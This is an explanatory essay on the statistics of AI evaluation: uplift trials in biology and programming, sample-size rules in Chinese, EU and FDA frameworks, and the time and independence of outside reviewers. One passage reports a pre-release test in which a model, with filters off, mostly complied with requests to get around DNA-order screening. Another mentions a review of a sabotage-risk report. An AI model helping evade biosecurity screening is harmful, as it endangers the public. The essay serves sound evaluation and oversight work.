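Suppose the clinic's doctors find that nearly all of the assistant's answers are good. Patients could still misread an answer, forget to mention an important symptom, or ignore the advice. Good answers might also make no difference if a search engine would have led patients to the same decision. Testing more prompts can't show whether the assistant helps patients, so the clinic needs an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without the assistant.

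Developers have the same problem when they test for misuse. A model might answer hard questions about viruses perfectly, while a beginner using it might still fail at laboratory work.

### Groups, controls and units

An uplift study is usually a randomized controlled trial. The clinic could recruit volunteers, describe some symptoms to each of them, and ask whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or stay at home. It would randomly assign each volunteer either the assistant or only a search engine. If the volunteers chose for themselves, those who picked the assistant might be younger or better with computers, and the clinic couldn't separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the assistant.

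The result depends on what the control group uses. An assistant that beats a search engine may do no better than the clinic's phone line, so the clinic should give the control group whatever the assistant would replace.

The analysis should count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even people who never opened the assistant. Otherwise it would compare the most motivated members of one group with the whole of the other. The people who grade the volunteers' decisions shouldn't know which volunteers had the assistant, though the volunteers themselves will.

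The sample size is the number of units randomly assigned, which here are people. Suppose each group has 36 volunteers who judge ten cases each, for 360 decisions per group. These decisions aren't independent, because a careful person will do well on most of their ten cases. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 360 decisions give only about as much information as 129 independent ones. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct takes about 350 independent decisions per group, so the clinic would need about 100 volunteers in each.

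### A power calculation

Now take a task so difficult that only 5% of people manage it without AI. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The formula for comparing two versions on separate prompts works for two groups of people as well:

n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.10² ≈ 137

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 140 people per group, or 280 in total. Other effects need very different numbers:

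| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | about 70 |
| 60% | 70% | about 350 |

These numbers are minimums. With so few successes, the team should use Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on a bell curve and needs about 160 people per group to detect the rise from 5% to 15%. Dropouts raise the number further.

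A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, would need about 110 people instead of 140, but it cannot show that the AI made people perform worse.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without any teaching. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them across the groups so that the assessors didn't know whose they were.

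The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks, which used low-risk materials and together modelled the steps of making a virus. Based on pilot simulations, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Detecting that difference with a one-sided test and 90% power takes about 75 people per group, so the trial was the right size for its assumptions.

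The assumptions turned out to be wrong. The plan had 58.5% of the internet group succeeding at one core task and 42% at another, but the actual figures were about 18% and 12%. Few people could then complete all three:

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
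| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

In the trial's main result, 4 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, against 5 of the 76 in the other group (P = 0.759). Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change a result like this. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead.

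Cell culture came closest to a significant difference, with a one-sided P-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the comparison was 79.7% against 62.5%, with a P-value of 0.025. I would not rely on that result much, because it excludes people after random assignment, and cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes that Hong and colleagues tested without correcting for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would require a P-value below 0.0125.

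### What the null result excludes

The interval for the main outcome excludes any gain above about 7 percentage points. That rules out the gain of 21.6 points in the plan and the gain of 15 points (from 12% to 27%) that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted in a companion survey. It would also rule out a rise from 5% to 15%, even though a trial of this size had only about an even chance of detecting one. Once a study has results, the interval is a better guide than power, which describes the study before the results are in.

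The interval doesn't exclude a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. A new trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The original trial already took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

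After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers decided to fit a Bayesian mixed model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the AI helped. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would give, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

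They also split four of the tasks into steps. The completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps. These are far from 22 independent results, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, and the same people worked on all the tasks. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gives an 81–96% probability, depending on the task, that the AI helped people get further.

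None of this covers trained biologists, or beginners who are much better at using AI. The models are also well over a year old.

### Why another study found a large effect

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or about 3.4 times as high.

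The tasks explain more of the contrast than the models, which can explain little of it because both studies offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues' participants worked at a computer, mostly on exam-style questions, which a language model can often answer by itself. Models working alone often did better than the beginners who were using them. In the laboratory, a person has to keep cells alive by hand, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group asked for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate.

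The outcomes were also different. On the computer, every correct answer counted, whereas the laboratory trial measured whether each person completed all three core tasks, so a person who did better on two tasks but got stuck on the third showed no gain.

The exception in Zhang and colleagues' study fits this explanation. On one long task, participants with AI scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference that was not significant. Both groups had received the key research paper, so the AI had less left to find. An error in the instructions also affected the scoring of that task, which makes the comparison less reliable.

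The study has 57 participants, but only ten of them did all the work on six of the eight test sets, alternating between questions with and without AI. The other 47 mostly did one programming or design task each. An effect this large is very unlikely to come from chance differences between the questions, but ten people are too few to estimate reliably how much beginners in general would gain.

### What practitioners run into

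*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews by RAND researchers and others with 16 people who had run such studies or were running one. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three had more than 1,000. A study of the median size, with 55 people in each of two groups, can reliably detect only large effects, such as a rise in the success rate from 50% to 75%, or from 5% to about 23%.

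The interviewees also described problems that a bigger sample doesn't solve:

- The model changes during the study. One interviewee saw the same model begin to refuse many more requests partway through. If everyone gets the new version at once, the comparison is still fair, but it no longer measures one fixed system. The laboratory trial had this problem as well, because GPT-5 came out in its seventh week.
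- The control group uses AI. In a drug trial, people without the drug usually can't get it, but anyone with a browser can find a chatbot.
- People differ in how well they use AI. A complete beginner may gain nothing today and a lot after six months of practice. A developer usually wants to know what people will manage over the years after release, which is a different question from what they manage this week.

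A study also loses power when people in the control group use the AI. Suppose the AI truly raises the success rate from 5% to 15%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it and benefits just as much. The control group's success rate is then 7%, so the measured gain falls from 10 points to 8, and the study needs about 240 people per group instead of 140.

Practitioners' remedies for cheating include locked-down laptops, separate rooms, and an amnesty at the end in which people can admit to it without losing pay. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network, and only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported any use of AI. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions. For the other problems, interviewees suggested asking the provider to freeze the model version, and either training everyone or balancing the groups by experience with AI.

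### Many tasks per person

A study can also get more information from each participant by having each one complete many tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial at METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers, who between them completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

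Differences in skill between programmers cancel out here, just as the difficulty of a prompt does when two versions answer the same ones. If N people each do T tasks, half of them with AI, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly:

variance = D/N + 4W/(N × T)

P is the variance in skill between people, W is the variance between tasks by the same person, and D is how much the effect of AI varies from person to person. If each of N people does only one task, the variance of the estimated effect is about 4(P + W)/N. If P and W are both 1 and D is 0.25, 16 people with 16 tasks each give as precise an estimate as more than 250 people with one task each.

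Adding tasks does not reduce the first term, so 16 programmers are still a small sample of programmers. The design also fails if the effect of using AI carries over to the tasks done without it. For example, a beginner who learned to culture cells with an AI's help would keep that skill when later tested without the AI.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which 96 Google engineers each did the same single complex task. Engineers with AI were about 21% faster, though Paradis and colleagues call the confidence interval large. The two trials don't contradict each other, since the engineers, tools and work all differed.

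From August 2025, METR tried to repeat its trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI (METR, 2026). Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Lowering the pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse.

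In the raw results, the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results very weak evidence about the size of the effect and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing. Using more than three times as many tasks as the earlier study couldn't correct for their absence.

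METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and assigning each programmer to work either always or never with AI. Assigning programmers this way would stop them from holding back tasks, but it has less statistical power and would probably deter even more of the programmers who like AI. Surveys cost less, and METR (2026) regards them as a useful complement, but warns that people have difficulty answering complicated questions about quantities. For example, the 16 programmers wrongly thought they were 20% faster with AI.

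### Graded outcomes, baseline measures and pooling

Scoring a task as pass or fail loses information when success is rare, because someone who nearly finished gets the same score as someone who never started. Suppose people's skill at a task follows a bell curve, and AI shifts the whole curve by about 0.61 standard deviations, which raises the share above the pass mark from 5% to 15%. A study that compares average scores needs 2 × 7.85 / 0.61², or about 43 people per group, instead of the 140 needed to compare pass rates.

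But the average progress score can rise without any more people reaching the pass mark. If only the finished product is dangerous, a study of partial progress gives a more precise measurement of a less important outcome. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further might eventually finish. This is plausible, but their trial can't confirm it. It is probably best to keep the strict outcome as the main one and decide before the study how to score partial progress.

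Measuring people's skill before the study also means fewer people are needed. If the earlier measure has a correlation of r with the final score, adjusting for it removes a share r² of the variance. With a correlation of 0.6, the 43 people fall to about 28. But the measure has to predict the outcome. In the laboratory trial, earlier biology experience had almost no relation to success at cell culture, while a test of non-verbal reasoning did predict it. The researchers gave that test at the end of the trial, too late to use it to balance the groups.

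Several teams can also combine their results. Four trials the size of Hong and colleagues' would together have about 300 people per group, almost enough to detect a doubling. Combining results works well only if the trials measure the same thing. An average of the laboratory trial and the computer study would describe neither. Some practitioners in the RAND interviews therefore want shared libraries of standard tasks. Even with shared tasks, each new trial would probably use newer models, so a pooled average would partly describe systems no longer in use.

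### Comparing the system with people

Some claims compare an AI system with people, for example that the assistant gives better advice than a nurse. The people's score is called a human baseline, and it has its own sampling error. Suppose ten nurses average 75% on the clinic's questions, with a standard deviation of 12 points between nurses. The 95% confidence interval for the average score of nurses in general runs from about 66% to 84%, so an assistant that scores 80% hasn't been shown to be better.

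In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from tests of AI models. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Readers can't interpret a claim that a model is "superhuman" without knowing how many people took the test and whether they were trying.

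*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the people's test and the model's, and to explain why if there is no human baseline.

Those differences can matter as much as the number of people. Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the beginners had up to an hour and a half on most of the question sets.

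## Do laws or standards set a minimum sample size?

Most rules don't set a minimum number of prompts. The EU's code for the most advanced AI models, the US and international guidance on automated tests, and the US rules for medical devices all leave the number to the developer. A Chinese national standard does give numbers.

### China's 1,000 questions

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect in November 2025. It mainly covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement and discrimination to breaches of privacy. An appendix gives minimum samples for testing this and related requirements:

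| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by keywords or a classifier | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
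| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |

The standard is recommended, not mandatory, as the "T" in its number (GB/T 45654-2025) indicates. The 90% figure is in the main text, but the sample sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, also finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

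The standard compares the observed share with the limit without allowing for chance. If 100 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable, the service passes, although its true failure rate could be as high as 11.7%. A service with a true rate of 11% would pass the human check about 17% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10% would require a limit of 84 unacceptable answers instead of 100.

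The overall percentage can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The tester draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which must include at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. Grossly inaccurate content, the risk that matters most to the clinic, is in the group that needs only 20. If a 2,000-question bank held only that minimum, a random half of it would contain about 10 questions on this risk, and an assistant that failed all 10 would lose only one percentage point.

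### The EU's three requirements

The European Commission (2025) took a different approach in its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET describes as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter might therefore apply to the company that provides the clinic's underlying model, but not to the clinic.

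Companies that sign the Code commit to evaluations with three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. The Code's examples of how to show this include "large enough sample sizes", measuring statistical power, keeping test data out of training, and blinding the people who label outputs or reporting how well they agree.
- External validity means that the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A company might show this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.
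- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Evidence could include a successful repetition by an independent team.

The Code doesn't define "large enough". It also lists sample size and power only as examples of evidence, so a company could argue that it has shown internal validity another way. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote the three qualities in both benchmarks and uplift studies.

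The Code is more specific about time and staff. It gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, including time to design, debug and analyse them. Evaluators might qualify by having a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, developing a widely used evaluation method, or working in the field for three years.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies if the company searches early and still can't find anyone qualified. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

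The other exception applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant capability benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". This is effectively a non-inferiority test in which higher capability counts as worse. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error but gives no figure. A company could therefore avoid an outside evaluation by using a benchmark too small to detect an increase in capability.

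### Guidance on automated tests

In the United States, NIST released its draft on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing the results. The comment period ended on 31 March, but NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version, and the international network was still citing the initial draft in July. (NIST's separate report on statistical models, AI 800-3, offers ways to calculate uncertainty and likewise isn't a rule about sample size.)

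The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using a power analysis "where possible" to choose the number of items, and running several trials of each item. It also says evaluators should report a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty. If an AI judge does the grading, the network recommends checking it against human judgements on a representative sample, but doesn't specify the size of that sample.

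The guidance suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. A benchmark of 100 items would then leave at most 30 for the final test, and even 30 correct answers out of 30 would be compatible with an error rate of 9.5%. A footnote sensibly warns that the absolute size of each set usually matters more than the percentage.

The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which makes its advice on power harder to follow, because a power analysis needs the smallest difference worth detecting, and that depends on what decision the result will inform. The guidance also excludes safeguard tests, uplift studies and propensity tests such as the clinic's, although most of its statistical advice would still apply to them.

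### How medical device rules handle the number

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates computer-assisted detection software, which marks places on a medical image where a doctor should look for something abnormal. For certain types of this software, a binding federal regulation quoted in the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) requires the test data to contain a "sufficient number of cases" from important groups of patients. There must be enough cases to estimate performance in each group, with a confidence interval.

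The rest of the guidance isn't binding, but it describes what a company should be able to show:

- The company fixes the hypothesis, the criteria for success and the statistical analysis before the study.
- It justifies the number of cases and the number of doctors who read them, on both statistical and clinical grounds.
- It reports how many cases have the condition and how many don't.
- It explains how it established the truth about each case, for example from a biopsy, a follow-up examination or a panel of doctors. Doctors on that panel shouldn't also be readers in the study.
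- Its confidence intervals allow for differences between readers and between cases and, where appropriate, for uncertainty about the truth.

A company needs enough cases to prove a separate claim for a group of patients only if it wants to make that claim. If it makes several such claims, it should correct for multiple tests. The FDA also discourages reusing test cases after the software has had more training. A company that reuses them should keep the developers away from the cases, log every use, and limit how often it uses each one.

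The FDA also recommends that companies ask it to review their study plans before they start. A company can then learn that its study is too small in time to enlarge it, which is one of the main benefits a fixed minimum would provide.

The total number of cases can be misleading unless those with and without the condition are counted separately. A clearance summary republished by the software company Innolitics describes a study of 379 dental X-rays, of which 190 showed a dark area near the tip of a tooth's root and 189 didn't. If one X-ray in fifty had such an area, a random sample of 379 would include about 8, far too few to measure sensitivity. The FDA therefore allows companies to add cases with the condition, but warns that readers may behave differently if they notice that disease is unusually common. The clinic makes the same choice when it collects 50 harmful answers to measure its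 AI judge's sensitivity.

Some devices have a fixed performance goal instead of a fixed sample size. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter of a regulatory handbook, gives a goal of 95% AUC for software that decides which scans a radiologist should read first. (The AUC is the chance that the software scores a random scan with the condition higher than a random scan without it.) Suppose a company wants an 80% chance that its whole 95% confidence interval will be above this goal. By a standard approximation, it needs about 300 scans with the condition and 300 without it if the true AUC is 97%, and about 1,600 of each if it is 96%.

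### 1,357 devices and 3 tests of patient outcomes

An accuracy study with a large enough sample doesn't show whether patients do better. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on an August 2026 review of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. The researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for published studies and followed links from the FDA's clearance summaries to a public register of trials.

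Only 34 of the devices (2.5%) could be linked to a registered prospective trial, which collects new data according to a plan. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials. Twelve of the trials had posted results, and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Only 3 devices (0.2%) had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology accounted for 78% of the devices, but only 1% of radiology devices had a linked trial.

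The review covers every cleared device, so it has no sampling error. The main uncertainty is whether the search missed trials, for instance because a clearance summary didn't link to one. But even if it missed two-thirds of them, only about 7.5% of the devices would have had a prospective trial. The other 1,323 devices may still have been tested in other ways, since the FDA accepts studies of old images for detection software.

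The usual route to clearance, called 510(k), explains much of the gap. According to TechTarget, a company only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and doesn't need independent evidence that it is safe and effective. Requiring a minimum number of images wouldn't change that standard. The researchers instead want the FDA to require companies to register prospective trials before it clears medium- and high-risk AI devices, and want insurers to tie payment to proven benefit.

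### Devices that generate text

None of this settles what evidence a chatbot needs. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set expectations for evidence, according to the FDA's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October.

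Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the proposed approach. A device's risk would depend on what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and on what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The amount of evidence could then rise with the risk, but the paper doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk would need.

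The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the device well afterwards. It says the maker must evaluate the finished device, so a good test of the underlying model wouldn't be enough.

The clinic can't yet tell from this paper how many prompts the FDA would expect, or even whether its assistant counts as a medical device. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance followed years later.

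### Should there be a fixed minimum?

The best argument for a fixed minimum is that it stops token testing. Under a rule that asks for a "sufficient" number, a developer in a hurry can test 20 prompts and call that sufficient. An inspector needs some statistical training to show that it isn't, but anyone can count to 1,000. A shared minimum also makes results somewhat easier to compare, because every developer's score has at least a known precision. (To compare two systems properly, the tester would also need the same questions and the same labelling rules.)

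The argument against a fixed minimum is that the right number depends on the claim, how common failures are, and how serious they are. A minimum of 1,000 would be far more than the 29 answers without a failure that a developer needs to support a 10% limit, but only about a third of the roughly 3,000 needed for a 0.1% limit. It would also require as much testing for an assistant that only gives the clinic's opening hours as for one that recommends doses.

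A developer can also meet a minimum without collecting much evidence, for example by writing 1,000 variants of a few templates. And a minimum can lead developers to stop at 1,000 even when their own calculation shows they need 5,000.

A better rule would set the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers and the confidence level, and let those determine the sample size. For example, a regulator could require the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers to be below 1% at 95% confidence, using prompts that represent real use and a method that accounts for related prompts. Very small tests would then fail without a separate minimum sample size, because even 20 answers with none harmful give an upper bound of 13.9%. The clinic's test, with an upper bound of 2.6%, would also fail.

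The regulator would still have to choose the limit, which is harder than choosing a sample size because it means stating openly how many harmful answers are acceptable. It would also need people who can check whether the prompts are representative. Where many similar services face the same limit, as in China, the regulator could do that work once and publish a table of sample sizes with the number of failures allowed for each. Small developers could then look up the sample size they need.

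## What can outside reviewers establish in the time they are given?

A limit on harmful answers gives little assurance if only the developer checks whether the system meets it. Suppose the clinic's developer runs a bigger test with 3,000 representative prompts and an AI judge, and reports 15 harmful answers. That is a rate of 0.5%, with an upper bound of 0.77%, so the assistant seems to meet the 1% limit. The clinic hires an outside reviewer to check whether it does.

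### New tests, repeated tests and audits

The reviewer could run new tests with their own prompts and labels. OpenAI describes independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. To support the 1% claim from scratch, the reviewer needs at least 299 prompts with no harmful answers, as the developer would. New tests can also show that the developer's prompts were too easy.

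Repeating the developer's test takes less preparation. The reviewer can rerun a random subset of the prompts and compare the outcomes prompt by prompt. If 10% of outcomes change between identical runs, rerunning 200 prompts will reliably reveal a discrepancy of about 6 percentage points. That is enough to detect a score reported as 90% that should have been 80%, but not a harm rate reported as 0.5% that should have been 1%. If the results match, the developer probably ran the test it described. A match doesn't show that the prompts resemble real use, because both runs used the same prompts.

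The reviewer could also audit the developer's data and labels without running the assistant. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about AI research and development, it concluded that a survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received unredacted sample data from alignment tests and asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions the argument depended on.

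### How much time reviewers get

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of outside evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. According to the standard, evaluators often need at least 20 business days, the same period as in the EU's Code. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, five business days with an Astra model before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days.

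Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary and limited it to the model's effect on AI research. It didn't assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy thresholds.

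Some reviews last much longer. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes one in which METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. But that review was about how fast the company's models were improving, so no product launch had to wait for it.

A short review can still find a large problem. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit got access to the model on Monday, 26 October and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off, earlier models had refused every request, but the new one refused only 2.1%. With all the production safeguards on, it refused every request. On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version,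 which refused every request even without the filters.

Reviewers can detect a change that large with only a few test cases. If the model had still refused 95% of requests, the chance of it complying with three in a row would have been about 1 in 8,000. A drop from 100% to 98% would have been much harder to notice, because a model that refuses 98% of requests has a 36% chance of refusing 50 in a row. The retest used the same benchmark as the first test, so by itself it doesn't show how the updated model handles other dangerous requests.

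### Fewer days means fewer labels

Some of the work takes the same time however long the review is. Suppose the clinic's reviewer needs two days to get the assistant running with the right settings and one day to write the report. On each remaining day, two doctors each read the same 120 answers, at three minutes per answer.

| Time allowed | Days left for labelling | Answers read by both doctors | Upper bound if none are harmful |
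|---|---|---|---|
| 20 business days | 17 | 2,040 | 0.15% |
| 10 business days | 7 | 840 | 0.36% |
| 5 business days | 2 | 240 | 1.2% |
| 4 business days | 1 | 120 | 2.5% |

Losing one of the five days would halve the sample. Even with all five days, the reviewer can't support the 1% claim if every answer is fine. Having each doctor read different answers would double the sample to 480, but the reviewer would no longer know how often the doctors disagree.

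Reviewers testing agents can also run out of time for repeated runs. If a run takes eight hours and the reviewer can keep 20 going at once, 120 runs fit in two days. The reviewer could run 120 tasks once each or 20 tasks six times each, but the runs would fill both days and leave no time afterwards to read the transcripts for signs of cheating. A reviewer may also be able to use only a few tasks, as METR did with five for Opus 5.5. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, even unlimited runs of five tasks give no more information than ten independent runs.

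A rushed capability test is also likely to give too low a score, because the reviewer has less time to work on elicitation.

### An audit of 100 transcripts

The clinic's reviewer audits the labels first. They draw 100 of the developer's 3,000 transcripts at random and have two doctors label them without seeing the judge's labels. A third doctor settles any disagreements. Measured against the doctors' labels, 5 of the judge's 100 labels are wrong, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the judge's error rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%.

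The judge was right about 95 of the 100 answers in the sample. None of the 15 answers it flagged were in the sample, so all 5 errors are harmful answers that it passed. This means that between 1.6% and 11.3% of the passed answers are probably harmful. Even the lower figure is above the clinic's limit, so 100 labels were enough to refute a claim based on 3,000 prompts. They could not have confirmed the claim, because even if none of the 100 answers had been harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share would have been about 3%, which is still above the limit.

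The interval is valid only because the reviewer drew the sample at random. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random draw of 100 has about a 0.6% chance of containing no errors. A developer that chose the transcripts could produce an error-free set every time by checking the labels first. It could also mislead the reviewer unintentionally, for instance by sending short transcripts because they are easier to read, when the judge makes most of its mistakes on long ones.

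A sound audit would go like this:

1. The developer fixes its labels and gives the reviewer a list of every run, including the ones it excluded.
2. The reviewer compares the length of the list with another record, such as the server logs.
3. The reviewer draws the sample with a random number generator and tells the developer which transcripts to send.
4. The doctors finish labelling before anyone shows them the original labels.

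The second step matters because exclusions can hide failures. Suppose the developer ran 3,200 prompts and dropped 200 as technical errors. If 30 of those 200 were harmful answers, the count rises from 15 to 45 and the reported rate from 0.5% to 1.4%, before anyone corrects the judge's mistakes.

Reading 100 answers takes each doctor about five hours, so an audit like this fits even into a four-day review. If time is short, the audit is probably the best place to start.

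### Payment, friends and future access

A reviewer who stands to gain from a good result can influence it through many small decisions, such as whether a borderline answer counts as harmful. A plan that fixes those decisions in advance leaves less room for such influence.

AEF-1 bars developers from controlling their evaluator's organization or finances, and it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. On its checklist, evaluators must state whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. During METR's long review of Anthropic, one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "no". METR disclosed the talks in its own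 list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but the checklist didn't cover them. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Adding a similar period to AEF-1 would be easy, but making reviewers independent of a developer that decides whether they get access to the next model would be harder. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but NPR quotes its disclosure that working with unreleased models and getting free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with those companies. METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.

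Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. That's a good reason to accept some personal ties and disclose them, but not to let the developer decide who gets access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this requires laws on when outside evaluations must happen and how extensive they must be. Tech Policy Press published a plan to create trusted institutions, modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, before the first disaster.

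### Who controls the test and the text

Under its published rules, SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs but never accepts funding that depends on the results. It also keeps some test items entirely private and regularly compares scores on these with scores on the items it has shared. If a model does much better on the shared items, it may have trained on them. The private set has to be fairly large for this comparison to work. With 200 shared items and 50 private ones of equal difficulty, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

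Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio tells readers if redactions materially affect its conclusions.

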